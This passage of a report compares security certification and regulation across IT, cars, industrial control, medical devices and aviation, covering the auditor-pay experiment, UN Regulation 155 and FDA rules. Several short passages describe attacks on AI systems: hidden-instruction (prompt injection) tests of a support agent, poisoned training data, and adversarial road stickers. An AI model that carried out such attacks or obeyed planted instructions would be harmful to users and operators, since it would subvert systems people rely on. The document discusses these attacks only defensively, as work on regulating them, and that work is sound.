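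Meridian Robotics, an invented company, had this kind of weakness. It averaged 2.78 for documentation and 2.72 for carrying out the work, but 1.86 for monitoring and 1.65 for coordination between layers. Its failures to meet requirements resulted in seven major and eight minor nonconformities.

The researchers also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators later found faults in how Cruise had communicated and reported the incident.

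The researchers could answer 51 of the 159 questions from the public record, and they found 50 nonconformities and one conformity. The car's movement caused the physical harm, but the weaknesses behind it were in the company's governance, the car's perception of the pedestrian, its decision to pull over, and human supervision. A list of nonconformities would grade two of them equally, as major, although they need different fixes. The one in communication and disclosure calls for changes in management. The one in how the car behaved after a collision calls for engineers to test the control software and make the car stay still when the situation is unclear.

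The figure of 50 out of 51 is not a score for Cruise, because accident investigators write about what went wrong and have little reason to document routine work that went well. The researchers also knew the outcome before they started, and ISO published the standard only two months after the accident. The researchers showed that the method can sort known failures usefully, but they did not show that an auditor using it in September 2023 would have spotted any of them.

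The grades depend on the assessor's judgement, and the researchers have not tested whether independent assessors would agree. They also say the method doesn't measure how easily someone could attack a system. At most, it can show a penetration tester where the company's records look weakest, which would still be more than the shop learns from an ordinary certificate.

### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

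The direct evidence for ISO/IEC 27001 is poor. The strong claim in the title of PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* comes from an organization in the certification business. The paper also reports that only about 24,000 companies were certified worldwide in 2014, so a short list of the largest breaches might well have included none of them by chance.

A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to prevention, which may help companies decide where to focus. But every organisation in the sample was breached, so the thesis cannot show whether certification lowers the risk of a breach.

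In Korea, 27 of the 263 companies with ISMS-P certificates, or about 10%, had suffered data breaches by December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily. This rate alone can't show whether the scheme is a formality, as critics concluded from it, because the rate among similar companies without certificates could be higher or lower.

Investors seem to value certification. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certificates and found that share prices rose more than expected. Investors may believe that certified companies are safer, or simply that they will win more contracts.

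The best-known figures in favour of certification come from Cyber Essentials, and they have risen over time. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Annual Review 2022* reported that certified small and medium-sized companies were 60% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. A year later the centre reported 80% fewer claims, based on data from 2022. In 2024, the scheme's tenth anniversary, a minister cited 92% in a speech that the UK government published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*.

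The 80% figure has a sensible comparison group, because the uncertified organisations held the same insurance policy. But organisations choose whether to get certified, and careful ones may be more likely to do so. To see how much this could matter, suppose in an invented example that certification has no effect, and that careful organisations make a claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 5%. If 90% of certified organisations are careful but only 10% of the others are, the certified group will claim at a rate of 1.4% and the rest at 4.6%. Certified organisations would then make about 70% fewer claims.

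The real groups may not differ that much, but there are signs that they do differ. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. On average, the holders rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, and the others rated theirs at 3.7. Most holders thought they would probably have put the controls in place anyway, and the evaluators acknowledge that such organisations may be "more predisposed" to good security. The holders are also unusual because there are so few of them. In early 2024 there were just over 31,000 among more than 5 million eligible organisations, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

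The insurance that comes with a certificate is also limited to organisations with a turnover below £20 million, so claims under it provide little evidence about large companies. In the same speech, the minister also said that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents through suppliers. The survey only weakly supports this. Among 315 organisations that used the scheme this way, 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% found it too hard to tell.

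The evidence for the controls themselves is better. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation by Such and colleagues in which the five controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, compared with none without the controls. Cyber Essentials therefore seems likely to prevent some common attacks, though probably fewer than the headline figures suggest. The scheme's narrowness may help, because it sets specific requirements such as installing security updates within 14 days, whereas under ISO/IEC 27001 much depends on which risks the company identified and how much risk it decided to accept. Neither result applies to attacks such as prompt injection, which the five controls were not designed to stop.

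A government could find out more by offering free certification to randomly chosen companies and comparing their claims, whether or not they accepted, with claims from companies that did not get the offer. Random selection would make careful companies about equally common in both groups. Economists have run a randomized experiment on another weak point of certification, the auditor's pay.

### When the client pays the auditor

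A company that wants an ISO certificate chooses and pays its certification body. If the auditors are strict, it can choose a different body next time. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests how this arrangement affects the truthfulness of audits.

They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose the right to work. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably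 not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
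- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of the factories still using it. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Many of the false readings were only just below the limit, where they would look plausible.

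Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false pass. The result held when the researchers compared the work of the same audit firms in both groups, so it can't be explained just by the new system attracting more honest firms. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

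The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, though other evidence from the study suggests that linking pay to accuracy had its own effect. The researchers also expected the changes to depend on one another. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a factory from offering the auditor a bribe, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

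Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors for ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001, have the same financial relationship with their clients. But the 29% figure can't be applied directly to security audits. Gujarat's regulator hardly used the audit reports because it did not trust them, while an accredited certification body has a reputation to protect and an accreditation body that observes some of its work. The more serious difference is that an engineer can repeat a pollution reading ten days later with the same equipment, while no instrument can show which of two security auditors is right about whether a risk assessment was adequate.

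Test results for an AI system are closer to pollution readings, because a second laboratory can check them. If the support company's auditor reports that the agent obeyed none of 300 hidden instructions, another laboratory can run 300 similar ones on the same version and compare the results. Random rechecks would therefore be easier to add to product testing than to a management-system audit, if the company keeps a copy of every version it releases.

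South Korea is moving partly in this direction. In April 2026 its government announced that assessors would carry out technical checks on site, including penetration tests, and would no longer rely mainly on documents. It will also assess each certification body's past reliability and consider the results when it distributes future work, according to Shin & Kim. That gives certification bodies a reason to be accurate even when a client would prefer them not to be. The government plans to have the whole reform in place in 2027.

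The shops that buy the support agent could act sooner. Twenty of them could split the fee for a penetration test, choose the tester and receive the full report. The company would only need to provide a test account.

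## What happened when carmakers had to comply?

Vehicle regulators can keep insecure products off the market, unlike shops that share the cost of a penetration test to learn more about the agent. Since 2022, carmakers have had to satisfy these regulators about cybersecurity before selling a new type of car in the EU. A well-known attack on a Jeep helped bring about this requirement.

### The Jeep recall

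In July 2015, researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek revealed that they could take over a 2014 Jeep Cherokee remotely. They got in through Uconnect, the system that connects the car's radio and screen to the internet. From there they could stop the engine and disable the brakes, the security news site SecurityWeek reported.

Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, had released a software update a few days earlier. Days after the announcement, it recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, reportedly under government pressure (Matthews, 2015, *Jeep Hack*). The company also closed a loophole in the mobile network that linked it to its cars (Krisher, 2015, *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking*). That fix could protect even cars whose owners never installed the update.

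FCA's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall R40 / NHTSA 15V-461*, described the exposure to unauthorised access as a safety defect that could cause a crash. US safety law could therefore deal with a hackable car, but only after somebody had found the flaw. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need no government approval before sale. The regulator issued cybersecurity advice in 2016 and updated it in 2022, but it is not binding, according to *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* (Oberti, Abrate and colleagues, 2024).

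The EU, Japan and many other countries use *type approval*, in which an authority examines each type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Regulators there could add security to an existing check. In 2020 the UN forum that writes shared vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation 155, which took effect in January 2021.

### A certificate for the company, then approval for the car

The current text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires a carmaker to get a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS) before it applies for approval of each vehicle type. A vehicle type is roughly a model with a particular electronic architecture and set of outside connections.

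The CSMS must include processes for finding and treating risks, testing vehicles, keeping risk assessments current and responding to attacks. These processes must continue until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The carmaker must deal with serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation doesn't specify a number of days.

The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority may check the carmaker at any time and must withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. The authority can then withdraw approval from the vehicle types that relied on the certificate. Poor monitoring at head office could therefore stop sales of a car whose electronics have not changed.

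For the vehicle itself, the carmaker must do an "exhaustive" risk assessment that includes outside systems and suppliers, then put proportionate defences in place and test them. The authority, or a testing organisation working for it, reads the documents and then tests a sample vehicle to check that it has the documented defences. The testers concentrate on the risks that the carmaker rated high, so if the carmaker rates a risk too low, the testers can also give it too little attention.

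The authority must refuse approval if, for example:

- the carmaker left out a threat on the regulation's list
- it found a risk but did not protect the vehicle against it
- it did too little testing
- it gave the authority too little information to judge.

The carmaker still proposes which risks are acceptable, as it would under a voluntary standard, but an official can now disagree and block the sale.

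At least once a year, the carmaker must report what its monitoring found, including new attacks, and confirm that its defences still work. If the report or the response to a problem is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the CSMS certificate.

### The threats every carmaker must consider

Annex 5 of the regulation lists 30 kinds of threat in seven groups and gives defences for them:

| Group | Example of a threat | Defence in the annex |
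|---|---|---|
| Back-end servers | An intruder gets into the carmaker's server over the internet | Security controls on the server |
| Communication channels | Somebody sends the car forged messages | The car checks that messages are genuine |
| Software updates | An attacker tampers with an update | Secure update procedures |
| Human actions | A mechanic unknowingly loads malware | Give each user only the access they need |
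| External connections | An infected device plugs into the diagnostic port | Security controls on the port |
| Data and code | A thief extracts a secret key | Protected storage for keys |
| Weaknesses in design | Engineers leave a debugging port open | Good development practice and thorough testing |

The Jeep attack would fall under several entries, including the one on bypassing the separation between a car's internal networks. The annex is a minimum, because carmakers must also assess "any other relevant risk". They must use the listed defences that are relevant to their risks, or another defence if a listed one is not enough.

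Some of the annex's wording is weak. The vehicle "shall" verify messages from outside, but measures to detect malicious messages on its internal network, like the forged lamp request in the headlamp example, only "should be considered".

### When the rules began to apply

A UN regulation sets the conditions for approval, and each country or the EU decides whether approval is compulsory. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, lists the EU dates for cars and goods vehicles on its page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Medam (2026) gives the EU dates for motorcycles and similar vehicles in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs*, a study of the legal boundaries around connected cars.

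| Vehicles | New types | Existing types |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, vans, buses and trucks | 6 July 2022 | 7 July 2024 |
| Cars and vans made in small series | 6 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 |
| Motorcycles and similar vehicles | 11 December 2027 | 11 June 2029 |

The later date for existing types gave carmakers two years to make current models comply or stop selling them. Cars already on the road could remain in use.

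The regulation also made some allowance for older designs, provided the type was first approved before July 2024. If a carmaker could show that it had been unable to develop a model under a CSMS, it could instead show that it had adequately considered cybersecurity during development. If a listed defence was technically impossible, the carmaker could use another. It still had to protect these models against the risks it found.

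### ISO/SAE 21434 as evidence

The regulation mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's staff should know. A separate UN interpretation document gives the standard a larger role. An Italian guide to the approval process, the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), repeats the UN document's position that the standard "may be used" as the basis for evidence. For instance, an auditor can use the clauses on concept, development and validation to assess the development phase, and the clause on production to assess the factory.

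Carmakers do not need a certificate to ISO/SAE 21434 to apply, and those that have one must still satisfy the authority. Unlike a harmonised standard, ISO/SAE 21434 does not give carmakers that follow it a legal presumption of conformity. They must also meet the regulation's own requirements, such as considering every threat in Annex 5 and reporting each year.

Auditors have their own guide, ISO/PAS 5112, published in 2022. It covers how to plan and conduct a CSMS audit, what skills auditors need and what evidence a company should provide. An auditor visiting the headlamp's carmaker might use it to prepare questions about monitoring, then ask to see how staff handled the last security notice about the Bluetooth chip. The guide does not cover assessing particular products. Neither does its successor, ISO/DTS 5112, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*.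 The Serbian standards body ISS records that the draft successor entered the formal approval stage in April 2026.

### How strict is the authority?

Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in Italy can be sold in Germany. That works well only if the authorities are about equally strict. *Cyber Security Approval Criteria* (2024) points out that there were no uniform criteria for assessing the vehicle itself, because ISO/SAE 21434 leaves each company to choose defences according to its risks.

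Italy created a pass mark based on scores of 2, 1 or 0 points for each requirement, and a single 0 means failure. To get a CSMS certificate outright, a carmaker needs an average of at least 1.7, which means earning 2 points on at least 70% of the requirements and 1 point on the rest. An average from 1.4 to just under 1.7 leads to corrections and one repeat audit. When the vehicle itself is assessed, any average below 1.7 is a failure.

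The Italian guide also describes good and bad practice. A requirement counts as unfulfilled if the carmaker does a risk assessment once and never repeats it, or if it bases its test programme on the assumption that the car is secure because nobody has reported a problem. These descriptions make scoring less subjective, but an assessor still has to decide whether a practice deserves one point or two.

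The regulation tries to align authorities' approaches by making them share their methods. At least 14 days before granting its first approval, an authority must upload its method and minimum performance levels to a secure UN database. Other authorities can comment. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a UN working group agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. Authorities had also held ten workshops on applying the rules by May 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Report of the Workshop on UN R155 Implementation* (2022).

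In 2026, governments were still arguing about who should issue the certificate. Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the carmaker's cybersecurity management system (CSMS) and another had approved the car, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. In May, Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed requiring the certificate and the approval to come from the same authority. A month earlier, a UK paper had warned of "huge consequences" for carmakers that use several authorities. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises both papers.

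The proposal makes sense to me for enforcement, because an authority that approved the car but never audited the company may find it hard to judge whether the company can keep its promises.

### Cars that left the market

Several carmakers stopped selling old models in the EU instead of redesigning them. Porsche withdrew the petrol Macan because converting it would cost too much, according to CarSifu's *Porsche to stop sales of Macan in EU due to cybersecurity rules* (2023). It also withdrew most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman, whose electrical architecture would have had to be redeveloped to comply, according to BusinessLive (2024). Volkswagen ended the Up, a small car it had sold for 12 years, and the Transporter T6.1 van. Hogg's *Volkswagen and Porsche are killing old models* (2024) also attributes these decisions to the cost of reworking the vehicles.

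These were ageing designs, so their makers had only a few more years of sales in which to recover the cost. The rules probably hastened the end of some models that would soon have been dropped anyway. Buyers still lost a choice, and Hogg suggested that cheap Chinese cars might fill the gap.

The withdrawals also depended on where the rule applied. The petrol Macan stayed on sale in the UK, as Autocar's *Porsche Macan to stay in UK as EU sales end* reported, and Porsche went on selling petrol sports cars in North America. Porsche did not withdraw the high-performance Cayman GT4 RS either, perhaps because cars made in small series had two more years to comply.

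The official assessment is short. Italy allows up to 21 days for a CSMS audit, from reading the documents to issuing the certificate, and up to 17 days for assessing a vehicle type. The larger costs come from changing the car and organising the evidence. Shu (2026), in *Smart vehicle rules are tightening as certification shifts to systems*, reports that compliance costs could rise as authorities look at software and whole systems as well as parts.

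Suppliers bear some of this cost. Only a vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under the regulation, and the Vehicle Certification Agency warns suppliers that manufacturers' security requirements may differ. A company that sells the same gateway to five carmakers might have to produce five sets of evidence. Oberti and colleagues report that some suppliers would like their own certificate, and the UK has drafted a scheme for approving components separately.

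### Are the cars more secure?

The market effects are easier to see than any effect on security. A simple count of reported vulnerabilities would be a misleading measure of security, because the regulation requires carmakers to look for flaws, and a company that looks harder will find more.

The Gothenburg researchers found a shift in flaws towards apps and cloud services. Better protection inside cars might be one cause, but carmakers were also adding apps and online services during those years, which would produce the same pattern without any regulation.

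The withdrawals prove that the regulation changed what carmakers sold, but not that the replacements are harder to hack. A better test of that would have the same team spend the same time attacking similar car models developed before and after the rules. Even then, researchers would have to separate the effect of regulation from general progress in security engineering.

### When the weak point is outside the car

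In 2024 Sam Curry and other researchers found flaws in a web portal for Kia dealers in the United States. They could use a car's licence plate number to get the owner's personal details and send commands to unlock or start the car. Kia fixed the flaws before the researchers published them.

Regulation 155 did not apply to those US cars. In Europe, it would have partly covered the problem. Annex 5 lists unauthorised internet access to back-end servers as a threat, so a carmaker has to assess it and protect against it. But the test that the authority must carry out is on a vehicle, and the car in this attack might pass. It could correctly check that each unlock command came from the carmaker's server and still unlock for an attacker, because the flaw let unauthorised people make the server send the command.

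The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, adds another set of rules. Medam concludes that software on a carmaker's servers that serves only the car remains under the vehicle regulations, while functions that the carmaker's phone app calls directly, such as remote unlocking, may fall under the act. Since September 2026, the maker of a product covered by the act has had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in it. Regulation 155 requires a report only once a year, or more often "if relevant".

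The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover forced the company to shut down its computer systems and stop making cars for several weeks. Regulation 155 did not cover that failure. The UN interpretation limits the CSMS to processes that matter for the security of vehicle types, and expressly excludes the rest of a company's information security management system. A carmaker could therefore meet every requirement for its cars and still have a factory network that one intruder can shut down.

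NIS2, a separate EU law for organisations, covers medium and large vehicle manufacturers and requires them to give an early warning of serious incidents within 24 hours. It does not apply in the UK, where Jaguar Land Rover has its headquarters. ISO/IEC 27001 could have covered the factories' systems if the company had included them in its scope.

Drivers also attach other companies' products to their cars, including trackers, dashcams and devices that plug into the diagnostic port. Medam sorted 75 vehicles, chargers, apps and other products by the EU rules that seem to apply. On his main reading, 47 fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, and three fall under neither that act nor compulsory approval under Regulation 155. On this reading, a tracker designed only for motorcycles falls under neither, although the same kind of tracker for cars falls under the act. On another possible reading of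 the approval rules, 25 products fall under neither.

Even when both sets of rules apply, information may not reach the company that needs it. Suppose a researcher finds that a plug-in tracker lets attackers send messages to a car's brakes. Medam found no provision that obliges the tracker's maker to tell the carmaker, unless they have a contract. Without one, the carmaker has to notice the problem through its own monitoring. The researcher may also struggle to reach the tracker's maker. In an earlier study that Medam cites, Wen and colleagues could find no contact for the makers of 30 out of 77 such devices.

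### China's fixed tests

China's mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, is more prescriptive. It also requires a management system, and Oberti and colleagues described the draft as aligned with Regulation 155. But it adds technical requirements for the vehicle and test methods for checking them. The standard has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, a year later than Oberti and colleagues had expected, and will apply to existing types from January 2028.

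One requirement is that a car's systems with outside connections must not contain a serious vulnerability that a recognised industry database published more than six months earlier, unless the carmaker has dealt with it. Two laboratories scanning for such flaws should get much the same results. Under Regulation 155, by contrast, the authority checks whether the carmaker's defences suit its own risks, which leaves far more room for disagreement.

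Engineers may design for fixed tests, and an attacker can choose a method the tests don't cover. The list of published flaws grows without a revision of the standard, but somebody has to update the rest. A regulator could reasonably want fixed tests for well-understood weaknesses and a risk assessment for everything else. Carmakers selling in both markets would like to reuse their evidence, but Oberti and colleagues noted that China still had to decide how to treat CSMS certificates issued under the UN rules.

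### Driving functions that use AI

A car that steers itself relies on trained models to recognise lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It addresses harm caused by a model's wrong outputs, for example when a network misses a pedestrian because too few of its training images were taken at night. ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 cover deliberate attacks.

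Some problems involve both safety and security. In the risk assessment described earlier, Pavlitska and colleagues gave a high rating to a sticker that makes a neural network mistake a vehicle for empty road. A safety engineer might treat the sticker as a rare image and estimate how often cars will encounter one, but that estimate is of little use if someone is putting up stickers on purpose. A security engineer might look for a break-in and find none, because the camera and the software are working as designed.

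Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and it is debatable whether a sticker on the road is such a threat. The closest example in Annex 5 is a magnet that falsifies a sensor's reading. The annex doesn't list poisoned training data separately either, though an authority could classify it as software engineered to enable an attack. Carmakers must also assess any other relevant risk, which gives the authority grounds to ask about stickers and poisoned data, but its staff would have to think to ask.

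Retraining could also go unreported. A carmaker must notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance. If it retrains the pedestrian detector on new images, its engineers may see only a safety improvement and overlook the possibility that some of the images are poisoned. It would help to have the safety and security teams jointly approve each new set of training data.

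In June 2026 the UN adopted its first global rules for fully self-driving vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that manufacturers must test their systems, submit their safety management to audits, monitor vehicles in use and record data. The rules will let companies other than the manufacturers operate fleets of these cars, and these operators may be able to switch off the automated driving remotely.

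That creates a risk that the UK raised in April 2026. Regulation 155 requires carmakers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator is a customer. An attacker who breaks into the operator's office could send the cars commands that look legitimate. The UK proposed that carmakers identify these risks and tell operators the minimum security for any workstation that connects to the vehicles. The company selling the support agent could do the same for its shops, since anyone who takes over a shop manager's account may be able to raise the refund limit.

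## How do other regulated sectors do it?

Carmakers need official approval before they sell a new model. Manufacturers in four other sectors also work to security standards, but who checks their work varies. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and national authorities oversee aviation, and makers of most connected consumer products check their own.

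| | Industrial control | Medical devices (US) | Aviation (EU) | Connected products (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is examined | The development process and the product's security functions | The device, the records of its development and the plan for updates | The aircraft's design and, separately, the organisations that build, fly and maintain it | The product and the maker's handling of flaws |
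| Who checks | The buyer or a certification body | The FDA | EASA or a national authority | Usually the maker, sometimes an outside body |
| What happens after sale | The maker handles reported flaws and issues updates | The maker looks for flaws and issues updates | Organisations manage their risks and report incidents | The maker issues updates, usually for at least five years, and reports flaws under attack |
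| Penalty | A lost contract or certificate | Refusal or enforcement action | Refusal or loss of the right to operate | Fines, withdrawal or recall |

### Industrial control: levels based on the attacker

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the computers that run factories, power stations and waterworks. Part 4-1 has eight groups of requirements for how a supplier develops its products: managing the work, specifying security needs, design, coding, testing, handling reported flaws, issuing updates and writing instructions for users. Part 4-2 lists the security functions that a component should have.

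The series defines four **security levels** by the attacker that a system should resist:

| Level | What the system should resist |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidents and casual misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial systems and moderate motivation |
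| 4 | An attacker with the same methods and knowledge, but extensive resources and high motivation |

Part 4-2 sets requirements for each level. At level 1, for example, a component must identify the people who log in. At level 2 it must identify each person individually, which rules out shared accounts, and at level 3 it must also require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

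The owner of a plant divides it into zones and sets a target security level for each. A water company might choose level 3 for the equipment that adds chlorine and level 1 for the office printers, then ask suppliers for components that can reach those levels. A component that can reach level 3 may still fall short once installed, for instance if an engineer turns off two-factor authentication.

These levels are easier to write into a contract than a TARA is, because the buyer and supplier work from the same list of functions. But the list can become outdated as attackers become more capable. If an AI tool gives an unskilled person expert knowledge of industrial systems, the functions required at level 2 may no longer stop the attackers they were meant to stop. The plant owner would then need to choose a higher level, or the committee would need to revise the list.

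Customers usually enforce the standard through contracts. Certification bodies issue separate certificates for a supplier's development process and for individual products. Under ISASecure, the best-known scheme, product certification also involves technical testing.

Certified industrial equipment can still have serious flaws. In 2022 the security company Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a study of 56 flaws in equipment from ten manufacturers, and reported that 74% of the affected product families had some kind of security certificate. Many of the flaws were basic design weaknesses, such as a controller that obeyed commands without checking who sent them. The certificates came from various schemes, some much narrower than IEC 62443, and Forescout did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so the figure does not show whether certification makes such flaws less common.

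IEC 62443 has no separate requirements for trained models, but its zones would suit them. A plant that lets a model adjust its valves could put the model in one zone and conventional code that rejects any dangerous setting in another.

### Medical devices: the regulator reads the evidence

In December 2022 the US Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Since March 2023 the section has applied to any new "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker could exploit. The FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a device with a USB port counts even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online.

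The manufacturer has to give the FDA three things before sale:

- a plan for finding and dealing with flaws after sale, including flaws that outside researchers report
- evidence of processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure
- a **software bill of materials** (SBOM), which lists the software components in the device, including those from other companies.

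The law also requires the manufacturer to fix known unacceptable flaws through updates on a regular cycle that it can justify, and to fix critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

The guidance is not binding, but it explains what FDA reviewers look for. For example, manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or replay messages. They should also submit penetration test reports that state who did the testing, how independent the testers were, how long they had and what they found. If an outside company did the test, the FDA wants that company's original report. A shop that buys the support agent would rarely see that much evidence.

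The FDA rates ease of attack, as a TARA does, but it also tries to keep the ratings from going out of date. Before sale, the manufacturer should either assume the worst case or explain why a milder rating will hold for the device's whole life. The FDA reasons that if a penetration tester can exploit a flaw today, attackers will probably find it easier later. Under this rule, the support company could not rate the theft of its weights "very low" just because it would take an expert six months now.

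Manufacturers can choose their own development process. The guidance suggests several, including the US edition of IEC 62443-4-1 and **IEC 81001-5-1**, a 2021 standard that adapts the same practices to health software. A company that already makes industrial controllers could therefore reuse much of its process for a medical device, but it would still have to assess how an attack could harm patients.

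### What the FDA can refuse

Since October 2023, the FDA has been able to refuse to accept a device submission that does not meet section 524B, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. It can also reject a device after reviewing the submission.

Many medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. FDA guidance gives the example of alarm software for a nurses' station that lacks the encryption to resist a recently discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more evidence, and if the manufacturer's answer is inadequate, it would probably find that the software is not equivalent. Security requirements can therefore become stricter without a change in the law, because a manufacturer can't defend a weakness by saying an older device had it too.

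The FDA checks some documents more closely than others. Nastassia Tamari, who leads its work on device security, told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the agency doesn't necessarily check that a software list is accurate. The lists are also hard to compare because one manufacturer writes "Windows 2000" and another writes "Win 2K". She said the FDA does not expect a device with no vulnerabilities and mainly wants to see the manufacturer's plan for dealing with them.

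*Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026), by Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells security services to device makers, analyzes more than 30 letters in which the FDA asked manufacturers for more information. In about 90% of the letters, the FDA raised gaps in the software list, which manufacturers had usually provided but without details such as the date when support for a component would end. Reviewers also rejected automated scans that companies offered in place of penetration tests. The letters are not a random sample, so they don't show how often the FDA objects overall, but they do show that reviewers read the evidence and ask for more when they find it inadequate.

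It is harder to tell whether devices have become safer. Rules for new products do little for old ones, and Tamari said that some unsupported devices are still in use after more than 20 years. *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services* examined official US warnings about flaws in such devices, including an insulin pump and a syringe pump. It found that 42% of the attacks could be carried out remotely and 92% were of low complexity. Manufacturers can sometimes repair devices already in use. In 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States, and patients had to visit a clinic for a software update.

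Manufacturers that sell to the US government also risk a whistleblower lawsuit if they misstate their security. Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies insecure systems and falsely said their software met ISO and NIST security standards. A former Illumina director brought the case and received $1.9 million of the settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. No court found Illumina liable, but the case gives companies a reason to be careful with self-declarations, since an employee who knows one is false can earn a large reward for reporting it.

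### AI in medical devices

The FDA's security guidance applies to devices that contain AI. Separate FDA guidance on AI goes further and recommends a threat model that covers data poisoning, model stealing and inputs designed to fool the model, according to *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, a comparison of Korean, US and EU rules.

The law firm Hogan Lovells has noticed a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about the security of AI devices, on subjects such as data poisoning and access to personal data. Some of the questions concern products that never connect to the internet. The firm links the increase to draft guidance the FDA issued in January 2025 and to a report on machine learning from AAMI, a US body that writes standards for medical technology.

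Retraining is a weak point, as it is for cars. The FDA asks for less evidence about changes that are unlikely to affect security, such as an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. Retraining a model on poisoned scans could fit that description. The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer could still ask about the data, and a careful manufacturer would supply that evidence unprompted.

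The FDA has not settled its approach to medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking how it should assess the risks of these devices and monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

### Aviation: the aircraft and the organisation

The aviation industry's main security standard, called DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe, sets out a process for dealing with deliberate electronic attacks on an aircraft. Engineers define which systems they are protecting, work out what an attack on each could do to the aircraft, and rate the effect on the scale they already use for accidental failures. The scale runs from no effect on safety, such as a failed reading light, to catastrophic, which a false altitude reading might be. The worse the effect,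 the stronger the protection and the evidence for it have to be. Companion standards give detailed methods and explain how to keep an aircraft secure in service.

Since 2021, EASA has required designers of new large aircraft to protect them against attacks that could affect safety, and it accepts ED-202A as one way to show compliance. The US Federal Aviation Administration has for years set special security conditions for individual designs, such as the Boeing 787, and in 2024 proposed general rules to replace them.

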